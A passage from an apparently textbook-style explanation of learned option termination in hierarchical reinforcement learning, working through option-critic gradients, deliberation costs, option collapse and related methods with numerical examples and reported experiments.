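In the examples so far, a designer supplied β, or the agent overrode it by comparing values. An agent can also learn β from experience, along with the intra-option policies. To do so, it needs a measure of how good each state is as a stopping point, and researchers have proposed several.

### The option-critic architecture

Much later work on learned termination builds on the option-critic architecture of Bacon and colleagues. Most earlier methods first looked for subgoals, such as doorways, and then trained a policy to reach each one. Training one such policy can take as much data and computation as solving the whole task. With option-critic, the designer chooses only the number of options, and the agent learns them from the task's own reward as it works. In the four-room version of the experiment, all options started out identical, with random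 movement and β = 0.5 in every cell.

The option-critic architecture takes its name from actor-critic methods. The actor produces behaviour, and here it consists of the intra-option policies, the termination functions and the policy over options. The critic estimates values. The intra-option policies have adjustable parameters θ, and the termination functions have adjustable parameters φ. For each parameter, the agent estimates a gradient, which is the rate at which the expected discounted reward changes as the parameter increases. It then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that raises that reward.

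Bacon and colleagues derived a formula for each kind of gradient. For the intra-option policies, the critic needs the value of a single action taken while an option is active:

Q(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) U(s′,o)

This is the bracketed part of the recursion for option values, with U again the value on arrival. The intra-option policy gradient theorem then states:

gradient for θ = Σ n(s,o) Σₐ [∂π(a|s)/∂θ] Q(s,o,a)

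The outer sum runs over all state-option pairs, and n(s,o) is the expected number of times the agent is in s with o active, with later visits discounted. The formula raises the probability of high-value actions, most strongly in situations that occur often. With only one option, it becomes the ordinary policy gradient, so Klissarov and colleagues call it a strict generalisation of that result.

Q(s,o,a) includes all reward that follows the action, even after the option has ended. A robot that trains an open-the-door option on a subgoal learns to get the door open. With option-critic, it might learn to open the door more slowly and end up in a better position to carry a tray through.

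### Why the termination gradient contains the advantage

The termination gradient theorem gives the corresponding formula for φ:

gradient for φ = −Σ m(s′,o) [∂β(s′)/∂φ] A(s′,o)

Here m(s′,o) is the discounted number of times that the agent arrives in s′ with option o still active. Each arrival is counted before the stopping test, because β has no effect until the agent arrives in a state.

The formula follows from the value on arrival, U = Q − βA. If Q and A stay fixed, a small increase in β changes U by −A times that increase.

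Q and A also change with φ, because they depend on later stopping tests, where φ alters β too. The same calculation applies to the value on arrival at each later test and gives another term of the form −[∂β/∂φ]A. Adding these terms over every future arrival, with a factor of γ for each step of delay, gives the sum in the theorem.

Designers often introduce the advantage in reinforcement learning by subtracting an average to reduce noise. Bacon and colleagues point out that here it follows directly from the derivation. They also describe the theorem as a gradual version of interruption, since the gradient raises β a little each time instead of setting it to 1 at once.

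### One update with numbers

In the simplest version of the algorithm, each time step has five parts:

1. The active option's policy picks an action, and the agent observes the reward r and the new state s′.
2. The critic moves its estimate of Q(s,o,a) towards r + γU(s′,o), as in intra-option Q-learning.
3. The agent adjusts θ in proportion to Q(s,o,a), so that actions with high values become more likely.
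4. It adjusts φ by −α [∂β(s′)/∂φ] A(s′,o), where α is the learning rate.
5. The option stops with probability β(s′). If it stops, the policy over options chooses again.

Steps 3 and 4 use no explicit counts n and m, because the agent makes more updates in situations it meets more often. Leaving out the discount on later visits biases the estimates slightly. Bacon and colleagues accept this bias because unbiased estimates generally need too much experience.

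At the half-open door, β was 0.4 and the advantage of open-the-door was −0.15. Suppose that β in this state depends on one parameter through the sigmoid function, β = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)), which keeps β between 0 and 1. Then β = 0.4 corresponds to φ = −0.405, and the slope ∂β/∂φ is β(1 − β) = 0.24. With a learning rate of 1, the update is

φ ← −0.405 − (0.24 × −0.15) = −0.405 + 0.036 = −0.369

The new β is 0.409, and the value on arrival rises from 0.660 to 0.661. If the advantage had been +0.15, β would have fallen to 0.391.

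If the advantage stayed at −0.15, the robot would need about 100 such updates to raise β to 0.9 and about 630 more to reach 0.99. The sigmoid is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so β changes very slowly there, and a β that has wrongly settled near either value takes a long time to correct. A neural network uses the same parameters to compute β in many states, so an update at one door can also change β at another.

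*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) restates both theorems for work on termination inside language models.

### What the original experiments found

Bacon and colleagues tested whether learned options help when a task changes. On the four-room floor, the goal started in the east doorway and moved to a random cell in the lower right room after 1,000 episodes. Moves failed one time in three, γ was 0.99, and the only reward was +1 at the goal. They compared option-critic with two agents that used primitive actions, an ordinary actor-critic and one that used SARSA, a method that learns action values. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as the others and recovered faster after the goal moved.

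With both four and eight options, termination was more likely near the doorways. Sutton and colleagues had built this into their hallway options by hand, whereas option-critic learned it from reward. In Pinball, a task that involves steering a ball through a maze of obstacles, option-critic learned a nearly optimal set of options within 40 episodes.

The Atari experiments tested whether the method worked with a neural network and screen images. The agent learned eight options in each of four games: Asterix, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest and Zaxxon. It used the same settings in every game and trained for as many episodes as DQN, a 2013 system that chooses primitive actions. It scored higher than the original DQN in every game except Ms. Pacman. In a separate run of Seaquest with two options, one specialised in sequences with the up button and the other in sequences with the down button.

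These results showed that an agent could learn options and their endings together without an obvious loss of speed. However, *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) concludes that options helped mainly in transfer to new tasks, and did not clearly improve on a flat policy (one without options) on the original task.

The termination gradient relies on the assumptions that the critic's values are accurate, that stopping has no penalty and that the current task is the one that matters. An estimate that is 0.15 too low can cause the same update as a real disadvantage of 0.15, so a robot may learn to let go of the knob halfway through a turn. Bacon and colleagues also found that options tended to get shorter during training, and they added 0.01 to the advantage to make options last longer. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) instead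 adds a deliberation cost for stopping.

### Stopping where the ending is predictable

*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) removes the task reward from the termination objective. The intra-option policies still learn from reward, but β is trained to make the option's final state predictable by minimising its entropy, H(final state | option), which measures how widely the endings are spread. The entropy is 0 bits if an option always ends in the same hallway, 1 bit if it ends in either of two hallways equally often, and about 4.6 bits if it ends in any of 25 cells equally often.

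The objective favours low entropy in where an option ends because options are useful when they compress information. A planner needs a model of where each option ends, and that model is much simpler for an option with one ending than for one with 25. The entropy is calculated over the endings from all starting states together. Otherwise, an option could meet the objective by ending in a different place for each starting state, as long as it always ended in the same place from any given one.

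The agent learns to predict how likely an option is to end in each state and uses these predictions as the critic for β. After each run, it compares the states the option passed through with the state where it stopped. Suppose an option ends in the hallway in 60% of runs and in the cell just before it in 10%. After a run that passed through this cell and stopped in the hallway, the main term of the update for the cell is ln 0.1 − ln 0.6 = −1.79, which lowers β there. If a run passed through the hallway and stopped in a state where the option ends less often, the term for the hallway would be positive and raise β there. Another term corrects for the state where the run began.

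The derivation assumes that every option eventually stops and that changing β does not change where the agent starts its options. An option that never stops has no final state, so its entropy is meaningless. The algorithm did not produce such options in the experiments, but the paper leaves open how to rule them out in general.

The main test used a top-down image of the four-room floor. The goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. The options had no access to the goal's location, but the values used to choose among options depended on it. The Termination Critic learned a β that was high in small areas and low elsewhere. Option-critic with a deliberation cost tended to learn a β that was either 0 or 1 everywhere, and it performed worse throughout learning. That comparison averages over all the deliberation costs tried, and option-critic is very sensitive to this cost, so a well-chosen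 cost might have narrowed the gap.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested whether predictable endings help a planner. They made sets of four options, varying the targets and how precisely the options stopped. For every possible goal, they ran ten rounds of value iteration with the options and the primitive actions. More predictable options generally gave better plans. The options from the Termination Critic did about as well as the more precise options with randomly chosen targets. This supports aiming for predictable endings, but it does not show that the Termination Critic finds better places to stop than random selection does.

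An option that always ends in the same state minimises the entropy, whichever state that is. In a small example with three states, learning usually concentrated termination on the most frequently visited one. A robot that often gets stuck with its gripper on the knob of a shut door could therefore learn to end open-the-door at that point, which would make the ending perfectly predictable but leave the door shut. The objective also suits some tasks badly, such as finding a lost key, where the option should stop wherever the key turns up, which may be a different place every time.

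### Stopping in different places

If every option ends in the same hallway, each is perfectly predictable, but choosing among them does little for exploration. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, therefore train β so that different options end in different places. Their method, InfoMax Option Critic, maximises the mutual information between the option and its final state, given the state where it started:

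I = H(final state | start) − H(final state | start, option)

The first entropy measures how widely endings are spread across all the options together, and the second measures how widely they are spread within a single option. The difference is large when the options end in different places but each one ends predictably. The table shows this for four options that the agent starts in the same cell and chooses equally often.

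| Where the four options end | Spread across all options | Spread within one option | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same hallway | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Each in its own hallway | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Each in any of four hallways, at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The Termination Critic would treat the top two rows as equally good, because it scores each option separately.

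A model of final states is hard to learn when there are many states. Kanagawa and Kaneko instead train a classifier to predict which option ran, given the states where it started and stopped. If the classifier assigns the correct option a probability of 0.8 given a state along the way, but only 0.4 given the state where the option stopped, the update raises the termination probability β in the earlier state, because stopping there would have made the option easier to tell apart from the others.

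The first test of InfoMax Option Critic used a four-room floor with two goals worth +1 near the start and one worth +2 in the farthest room. An agent without options settled on one of the nearer goals in all ten trials. InfoMax Option Critic found the best goal in most trials, while two versions of option-critic found it only occasionally. One of those versions shared all of the new method's improvements except the termination objective, so the comparison gives some direct evidence that diverse endings help. On a similar floor with simulated physics, the new method found the best goal in four of five trials.

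In a billiards task where the goals moved every million steps, the new method did only as well as the improved option-critic. In the physics version of the four rooms, it performed significantly worse with eight options than with two, four or six. Kanagawa and Kaneko could not reliably reproduce the Termination Critic's reported results, so they did not compare the two methods directly.

Maximising mutual information makes sense if reaching many different places is useful. In a room with only one exit, every option for leaving should end at that exit, but this objective would favour options that stop in separate corners, even if the corners are empty.

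### Stopping when the data change

Change-point detection methods find moments when the statistics of a sequence shift. In *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series*, Arumugam, Fan and Liu (2025) use these moments as stopping points for options. They assume that a change in the data usually marks the boundary between two phases of a task, such as crossing a room and entering the next.

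The detector is a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences. It reads recent states, actions and rewards, and outputs the probability that a boundary has just occurred. The true boundaries are unlabelled, so the detector learns to reproduce marks made by an automatic rule, which places a boundary where the agent's prediction error spikes or the reward changes abruptly.

The agent then trains β to match the boundaries by adding a standard classification loss to the option-critic objective:

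loss = −y ln β − (1 − y) ln(1 − β)

where y is 1 at a boundary and 0 elsewhere. In the door example, with β = 0.4 and a boundary at the half-open door, this loss would raise φ by 0.6 at a learning rate of 1 and full weight. The advantage raised it by only 0.036. The labels can therefore change β much faster than small differences in value can, and they do so whether or not stopping earns more reward.

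In the four-room environment, the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. With four options, the new agents took 36% fewer steps to reach the goal than ordinary option-critic agents, and with eight options they took 32% fewer. In the 200 episodes after the move, they took about 65% fewer. In Pinball, their best reward was about 9,500, compared with about 8,500 for option-critic.

However, unlike the old agents, the new ones also started with policies that imitated segments of earlier behaviour, and they received a penalty if different options acted alike. The reported gains come from these changes and the new stopping points together, so they do not show how much of the improvement is due to better stopping.

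Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can be unreliable when the environment is very random. On a slippery floor, an unexpected slide in the middle of a room may cause a spike in prediction error, so that spot is wrongly labeled as a place for the hallway option to stop. The labels can also miss a real stopping point. If the robot has opened the same door a thousand times, it may predict the result so well that its prediction error doesn't spike when the door opens.

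### Choosing the duration at the start

An agent can also do without a learned β. The simplest way is to run every option for the same number of steps. Henaff and colleagues instead let the policy over options choose both the next option and its duration, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. A counter ends the option after that many steps, whatever has happened, unless the episode ends first.

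The Scalable Option Learning method assumes that the agent can judge, when it starts an option, how long that option should run. The designer gives each option its own reward. In NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a large dungeon, one option learns to increase the game score and another learns to regain health. The policy over options learns from the task reward, which in this case is the score.

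Choosing how long to run an option works well in a small game based on NetHack. The player has 40 steps to collect gold, worth 1 point per piece, and can end the game at a staircase for 20 points. Collecting only gold earns 20 points, as does going straight to the stairs. The best plan is to collect gold for 16 steps, which yields 8 pieces, and then spend 24 steps walking to the stairs, for 28 points in total. The agent learned to run the gold option for exactly 16 steps. For the stairs, it chose 32, 64 or 128 steps, all of which work because the game ends on arrival.

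Duration is harder to choose when outcomes depend on chance. In another small game, the agent fights a horde of zombies and must retreat to a temple to heal. If it commits to 64 steps of fighting and is badly hurt after five, it cannot switch to healing until they are over. A β that depended on health could end the fight immediately. The agent partly compensated by choosing shorter durations for fighting than for healing, since healing too long wastes time but fighting too long can be fatal.

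Henaff and colleagues also tested fixed durations from 2 to 64 steps in both small games. Durations that were too short or too long hurt performance. Letting the agent choose did about as well as the best fixed duration, so its main benefit was that nobody had to find that duration by trial and error.

### Results against flat agents in NetHack

Earlier methods for learning options were too slow to train for billions of steps. Scalable Option Learning runs at least 35 times faster than the four hierarchical systems that Henaff and colleagues measured, and at 86% of the speed of a flat agent. This speed let them train each agent on NetHack for 30 billion steps in about two weeks on one graphics processor.

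They compared four agents, with five runs of each:

- a flat agent that learned from the score alone;
- a flat agent that learned from a weighted sum of score and health;
- an agent with options that all learned from the score alone;
- the full method, with one option for score and one for health.

The full method earned the highest score, which was still rising at the end. The other three scored about the same as each other. Adding health to a flat agent's reward did not help, because it discourages fighting and exploring. Options alone did not help either. The advantage came from giving separate options useful rewards of their own and learning when to use each. The same pattern held for two other characters in the game.

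In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses durations from the same list of eight but has a much wider choice of behaviour. The policy over options sets a weight for each of five rewards, including rewards for exploring the map, eating and finding better armour, instead of picking one reward for an option to pursue. Each weight can take three values, which gives up to 243 combinations.

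The reason for the wider choice is a result by Fruit and Lazaric that splits an agent's total loss into two parts. One part is the reward the agent loses while learning to choose among its options, which shrinks with more training. The other is the number of steps multiplied by the gap between the best possible reward per step and the best that the options allow. Only better options can shrink this second part.

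Matthews and colleagues trained for 40 billion steps, again with five runs per method. They based the task reward on revealing new parts of the map rather than on the game score, because an agent can raise the score indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the first level. Their method learned more slowly than flat agents and Scalable Option Learning at first, overtook them at around 5 billion steps and finished with the highest reward. It was also the only method that regularly explored both early branches of the dungeon.

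Both studies show that options can outperform flat agents with very large amounts of training. Neither compares chosen durations with a learned β at this scale, so we don't know from them whether a termination function that reacts to events would do even better.

In the second study, Matthews and colleagues concluded that options helped by improving exploration rather than by the common explanation, that they let an agent take account of rewards far in the future. If the common explanation were right, performance should depend strongly on how heavily the policy over options discounts later rewards. They varied this discount factor in runs of 8 billion steps and found little effect. Even with a value close to 0.99, their agent did better than a flat agent with 0.9995, which gives far more weight to distant rewards.

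## Switching too often and switching too rarely

An agent that learns its termination functions from reward alone often ends up with options that last a single step. In this failure, called option collapse, the agent still has several options but chooses among them again after almost every action, so it acts like a flat policy. The usual remedy is to penalize the agent each time an option terminates. If the penalty is too large, the agent keeps options it should drop.

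### Why options collapse

Option-critic lowers β only where the option advantage is positive, and with a greedy policy over options it never is:

A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − maxₒ′ Q(s,o′) ≤ 0

Updates therefore leave the best option's β unchanged and raise the β of every worse option, so β never falls. Liu and Jing regard this drift towards β = 1 as a property of the objective, whereas earlier researchers treated it as a nuisance to work around.

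If the critic were always right, the best option in each state would keep its initial β, but a learning agent's estimates contain errors. Suppose two options are equally good in some state, but errors put each one ahead by 0.15 half of the time. Each option's β rises whenever that option is behind and never comes back down. With the sigmoid and the learning rate of 1 from the door example, β would climb from 0.4 to 0.9 in about 200 updates, even though neither option was worse. Harutyunyan and colleagues name this kind of noise as one cause of collapse.

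Many agents are not fully greedy and sometimes pick an option at random to explore, but this helps only slightly. If an agent chooses at random one time in ten between two options worth 0.80 and 0.60, and otherwise picks the better one, it picks the better one 95% of the time, so V = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.79. The better option then has an advantage of +0.01 and the other has −0.19, so the push towards longer options is 19 times weaker than the push towards shorter ones.

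The task reward does not correct the drift either, because primitive actions alone can earn the highest possible reward. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Bacon and colleagues gave this explanation when they first noticed the problem. Once β reaches 1, a longer option would earn no extra reward, so the task reward does not push β back down.

### What a collapsed agent still gains from its options

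Liu and Jing tested whether collapse does any harm. They trained option-critic agents on the four-room floor with a reward of −1 per step, and compared them with agents whose β they fixed at 1 in every state. After training, they froze each agent and calculated its expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The table averages 350 training runs on each of five versions of the floor, which differ in how often the agent slips or jumps at random.

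| Number of options | Steps with learned termination | Steps with β = 1 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

More options made the agents much faster, but it made no measurable difference whether an option could last longer than a step.

Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a flaw in how the intra-option policies learn. In the original settings, a policy commits to the first action that looks good in a state and then almost never tries another. On the version of the floor with the most random jumps, a typical option had committed to a wrong action in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. The extra options served as backups because they were wrong in different states, so the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. Even so, the agent with eight options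 picked a bad one in 43% of states where a good one was available.

Most of the flaw disappeared when the agents with β = 1 took a random action one time in ten during training. An agent with a single option then needed 37 steps instead of 963. Adding options made the agent slower, and with eight options it needed 85 steps.

With a reward only at the goal, learned termination had inconsistent effects during training. It cut the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options but raised it by 11% to 37% with eight. Neural-network versions showed no clear pattern. These are all small navigation tasks, so they do not rule out benefits from long options elsewhere. They do show that performance improving with the number of options is not evidence that the options last, although people often treat it as such.

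### Charging for each stop

*When Waiting is not an Option* justifies longer options with Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which takes an agent's limited computation into account when asking what it should do. Following an option is cheap, while choosing one may require slow planning. The agent therefore pays a deliberation cost, η, whenever an option terminates. If β is the same in every state, the average cost per step is

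η (1 − γ(1 − β))

With γ = 0.99, an option that always stops after one step incurs a penalty of η per step. An option with β = 0.1 lasts ten steps on average, which spreads one penalty over more steps and reduces it to about 0.11η per step.

The charge enters the value on arrival. With probability β the agent stops, pays η and expects V:

U = (1 − β)Q + β(V − η) = Q − β(A + η)

The termination gradient therefore contains A + η where it used to contain A:

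gradient for φ = −Σ m(s′,o) [∂β(s′)/∂φ] (A(s′,o) + η)

Suppose that β = 0.4, the active option's advantage A is −0.3 and the charge η is 0.5. The slope of the sigmoid is 0.24, as before, and the learning rate is 1. Without the charge, φ changes by −0.24 × (−0.3) = +0.072, and β rises to 0.417. With the charge, A + η = +0.2, so φ changes by −0.24 × 0.2 = −0.048, and β falls to 0.389. With η as a margin, the agent learns to keep an option unless a fresh choice is worth at least 0.5 more.

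The sign matters. With A − η, the sum in this example would be −0.8, and the charge would make options shorter.

An agent can learn its values from the task reward alone and add the charge η only in the termination update, as Bacon and colleagues did with η = 0.01, but it then ignores the charges for later stops. Alternatively, it can subtract η from the reward at every stop. Its values then include all future charges, but they are harder to learn.

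### What the charge did in Atari games

*When Waiting is not an Option* tests both ways of applying the charge in four Atari games, with up to 80 million frames of training. Without a charge, the average termination probability quickly rose to 100%. Higher charges lowered it by amounts that varied by game. The table shows final scores with no charge, final scores with η = 0.02 added only in the termination update, and the range of final scores across all nine combinations of charge and method.

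| Game | No charge | η = 0.02, termination update only | Range over all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 285–880 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 | 700–8,700 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 182–430 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 0–20,100 |

A suitable charge raised scores in every game, and by a very large margin in Hero. An unsuitable charge sometimes gave lower scores than no charge at all, and the scores do not rise or fall steadily with η. The scores are reported without any measure of spread, so some of the jumps between neighbouring settings may be chance. A3C, the flat method that the new agent builds on, had published scores of 552 in Breakout and 28,766 in Hero. Both are higher than any of these agents reached, although A3C's games began from different positions.

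The pattern of terminations is clearest in Amidar, a game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid and tries to cover as much of it as possible without meeting an enemy. Without a penalty for terminating options, the active option changed all along the player's path. With the penalty, the agent kept the same option over long stretches and terminated it at certain intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. Nobody had marked the intersections as subgoals. Along the stretches between terminations, the agent was continuing its option rather than stopping and picking the same one again at every step.

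The right η depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the advantages grow tenfold, and an η of 0.5 has the effect that 0.05 had before. Values also change during training, so an η that works early may not work later. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* reports this difficulty with simulated walking robots. Agents with two options and a positive η learned faster and did better than flat agents in most tasks, but the gains were not proportional to η.

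### Keeping an option too long

On the four-room floor with a single reward of +1, every option value lies between 0 and 1, so no option can be more than 1 worse than a fresh choice (A ≥ −1). If the η in the termination update is above 1, A + η is positive for every option in every state, so every update lowers β, however bad the active option is. This is the opposite of collapse, and the agent may follow its first option for the rest of the episode.

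A smaller charge can make the agent persist with an outdated option after the task changes. Suppose training has brought β down to 0.01 in some state because the active option led straight to the goal. The goal then moves, and the option's advantage in that state becomes −0.3. The sigmoid is nearly flat at 0.01, so even without a charge β needs about 360 updates in that state to reach 0.5. With a charge of η = 0.2, the sum A + η is only −0.1, and β needs about 1,080 updates. With η = 0.5 the sum is positive, so β keeps falling even though the option now leads the wrong way. In practice the delay is longer, because the critic must first learn that the old route has lost its value.

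Long options are also risky when the agent plans with an imperfect model. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* treats the choice of β as a balance between the deliberation cost and the model errors that build up while an option runs. It solves for the best termination probability in two separate cases, one where the agent has learned its model from limited data and one where something outside the agent's control keeps changing during an option but the agent observes it only when the option ends. For example, if a robot checks for people in the corridor only between options, its information becomes more outdated the longer each option lasts.

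### One option for the whole episode

Klissarov and colleagues describe a second way learned options degenerate, in which the agent runs a single option throughout every episode. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) notes that the result is the same as when options collapse to single steps. An agent with one option that never ends has only one policy, so it is an ordinary flat agent.

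One option can take over the whole task even if β is high, because the agent may stop the option at every step and pick it again. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this to options getting unequal amounts of training. In any given state, the agent updates only the option that currently looks best. That option improves and looks better still, while the others don't improve. A small lead gained by luck early in training can therefore grow until the agent uses only that option.

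The deliberation cost makes the problem worse. If a single option can represent a good policy for the whole task, an agent that never stops it earns the full reward and incurs no penalty. This solution would only tie with others on reward alone, but the deliberation cost makes it strictly better than any solution that switches. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) shows how the number of tasks changes this for an objective that penalises decisions. The agent does best to run one option per task if there are enough options to give each task its own, but when there are more tasks than options, the options have to cover stretches that several tasks share.

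The same paper illustrates this with four tasks on the four-room floor. The routes for all four pass through a hallway and separate one cell beyond it. If only one option is being designed, it is best to end it in the cell where the routes separate. Ending it in the hallway would add a decision to every task, and continuing past that cell would be wrong for some of them. An experimenter who wants several distinct options should therefore train on several tasks, or on a task with distinct phases.

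*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* reports the same dependence on the task. In standard walking and running tasks, the agent used one option to gain momentum at the start of the episode and never used it again. When slippery blocks of ice lay in the path of a hopping robot, the agent used one option to hop over clear ground and both options to get past a block. It was also the only agent that got past the blocks. Steady running may not have a second phase that needs its own option.

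### Learning where each option belongs

One response is to limit where each option competes. Option-critic does without initiation sets because gradient methods cannot easily learn a set, in which a state is either in or out. Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues (2020), in *Options of Interest*, replace the initiation set with an interest function, which gives each option a non-negative number I(s,o) in each state. The agent multiplies this number by the option's usual probability and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

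new probability of o in s ∝ I(s,o) μ(o|s)

At the half-open door, the policy over options picked open-the-door with probability 1/4 and push-through with probability 3/4. If the interest is 0.9 in open-the-door and 0.1 in push-through, the products are 0.225 and 0.075, and normalizing them gives probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. An interest function that takes only the values 0 and 1 is an ordinary initiation set.

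The agent learns each option's interest function from reward, using a gradient that raises interest in states where choosing the option leads to high value. Each term of this gradient contains the termination probability β(s′) as a factor, because the agent chooses a new option only after the current one ends. Interest therefore does not change where β is 0. Interest functions can help an agent that keeps picking the same option, but not one whose active option never ends.

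Khetarpal and colleagues first tested the method with a fixed, uniform policy over options. On the four-room floor, with four options and 70 runs, agents with interest functions reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic. Their options specialised in different rooms and tended to terminate there, while option-critic's options terminated everywhere. The comparison favours the new method, because the fixed policy meant that ordinary option-critic could not learn which option to choose.

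In later tests, both methods learned the policy over options, and the task changed partway through training. In a T-shaped maze with two goals, the experimenters removed the goal the agent visited more often. The agent with interest functions lost less performance than option-critic and a flat agent, and it recovered fully. With a simulated cheetah, the flat agent did best while the reward was for running forward. After the reward switched to running backward, the agent with interest functions reached the highest score. It used one option for each direction, so it kept some ability to run forward, while both of option-critic's options ended up running backward.

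In a maze with 16 options, Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent choose only options whose interest exceeded a threshold. A high threshold sped up early learning but limited how good the final behaviour could become. They also say that interest functions overcame both kinds of degeneration only "to some extent", and that they had not designed the method to do so.

### Charging by duration

A fixed η still has to suit every state and every stage of training. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, let it depend on how long the agent has stayed with the same option:

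η = 1/(1 + κ)

The counter κ grows while the agent stays with an option and returns to 0 when it switches. The penalty for switching is 1 just after a switch, 0.5 when κ = 1 and 0.1 when κ = 9, so frequent switching is penalized more heavily, and η does not need tuning.

In ten runs per task, the new agents earned more reward than ordinary option-critic in all four tasks with published scores. The largest gain was for a simulated four-legged robot, from 681 to 1,287, and the smallest was for a moon lander, from 191 to 226. Leal and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of agents given a fixed charge, so the gains could come from having any charge at all. Their algorithm has a plus sign in front of the termination update, which would shorten good options. This is probably a misprint, because their gradient formula has the correct minus sign.

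The formula does not remove the problem of scale. A penalty that starts at 1 is large in an environment where no option value exceeds 1, but small in a game with scores in the thousands. The time an agent has spent on an option also does not show whether that option is still a good choice. Leal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may depend too heavily on one option, and suggest smoothing the growth of κ.

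### Charging by what a switch would lose

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, base the charge on option values. Their method, OC², aims for a charge equal to the lead of the active option over its best competitor, or 0 if it has no lead:

y(s,o) = max{0, Q(s,o) − max Q(s,o′)}, where o′ ranges over the other options

A learned function C(s,o) predicts this target, and the termination update uses C + γA in place of A + η. The table compares three methods at the half-open door, with a greedy policy over options, γ = 0.9 and a correct prediction C. A positive number lowers β and a negative number raises it.

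| Option | Value | Option-critic, A | Fixed charge η = 0.5, A + η | OC², C + γA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push-through | 0.80 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| open-the-door | 0.60 | −0.20 | +0.30 | −0.18 |

OC² lengthens the better option and shortens the worse one, whereas ordinary option-critic never lengthens either and the fixed penalty lengthens both. OC² restores the downward push on β that a greedy policy over options removes, but only where one option is clearly better. When two options have nearly equal values, the target is close to 0, so the method does little to prevent switching back and forth between them.

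An agent cannot learn C by maximising its total reward after charges. If its policies and termination functions stay fixed, C affects that total only through the charges subtracted from it. On arrival in a state with β = 0.4, for example, a charge of 0.20 lowers the expected total by 0.08. Gradient ascent would therefore shrink C to 0 wherever the agent sometimes terminates an option, and the method would revert to ordinary option-critic.

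Ammoura and colleagues instead train the charge C with a separate loss, half the squared difference between C and the gap in value, y. They treat y as a constant during each update, so the update moves C towards y without also moving y towards C. The two still influence each other over time, because the option values include the charges. Whether this process always converges is an open question.

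### Four rooms and a moving goal

Ammoura and colleagues trained agents with four options on the four-room floor for 5,000 episodes, then tested each on 100 episodes with random starts and goals. The table gives averages per episode over ten independent training runs, each with a different random seed. A termination counts as a switch only if the agent then picks a different option.

| Method | Steps to goal | Terminations | Switches | Mean option duration |
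|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-critic | 26.6 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| Fixed charge, η = 0.005 | 33.0 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Fixed charge, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| Duration-based charge | 68.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| OC² | 19.1 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Every agent reached the goal in every test, and OC² found the shortest routes. The duration-based charge produced by far the longest options and the longest routes, which supports the objection that duration alone is a poor target. But the options of OC² lasted only three steps on average, so they are very different from the hallway options a designer would write, which cross a whole room. Ammoura and colleagues say the results do not show that the options specialised.

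They then used Pinball, the task of steering a ball around obstacles, and changed it after 250 episodes. In one version the goal moved, and in another the obstacles moved. The table gives the share of episodes in which the ball reached the goal. All three methods used the same discount factor.

| Episodes | Fixed charge | Duration-based charge | OC² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250, original layout | 92.6% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
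| First 10 after the goal moved | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| All 250 after the goal moved | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| First 10 after the obstacles moved | 87% | 74% | 100% |
| All 250 after the obstacles moved | 98.8% | 96.1% | 99.9% |

The difference between 52% and 18% just after the goal moved is the clearest evidence that a switching penalty based on option values makes the agent less likely to persist with an outdated option. When the old route loses value, the active option's advantage over the alternatives shrinks, and so does the penalty for leaving it.

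Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points for OC² and 38 for the fixed charge. With ten episodes in each of ten seeds, the fixed charge's average of 18.0% and standard deviation of 38.2 are possible only if the agent never reached the new goal in eight seeds, reached it eight times in one and reached it every time in the other. The 34-point gap between the two averages is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size could be much smaller or larger.

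Some of the other results are weaker. All three methods eventually recovered from the moved goal on every seed, with recovery defined as 90% success over 20 episodes, so OC² sped up recovery but did not make it more likely. After the obstacles moved, OC²'s success rate over the full 250 episodes was only about one point above that of the fixed charge. The Pinball tests did not include option-critic without a charge, so they do not show how much of the delay after a change comes from the charges.

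OC² depends on a critic that ranks the options correctly. Just after a change, both the critic and the predicted charge are out of date, so the agent may keep protecting an option that used to be the best. The method also assumes that every option is available in every state. If only one option can start in some state, there is no other option to compare it with, and the target is undefined.

### Telling the failures apart

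Four measures describe how an agent uses its options:

- The termination rate is the share of steps at which the active option stops.
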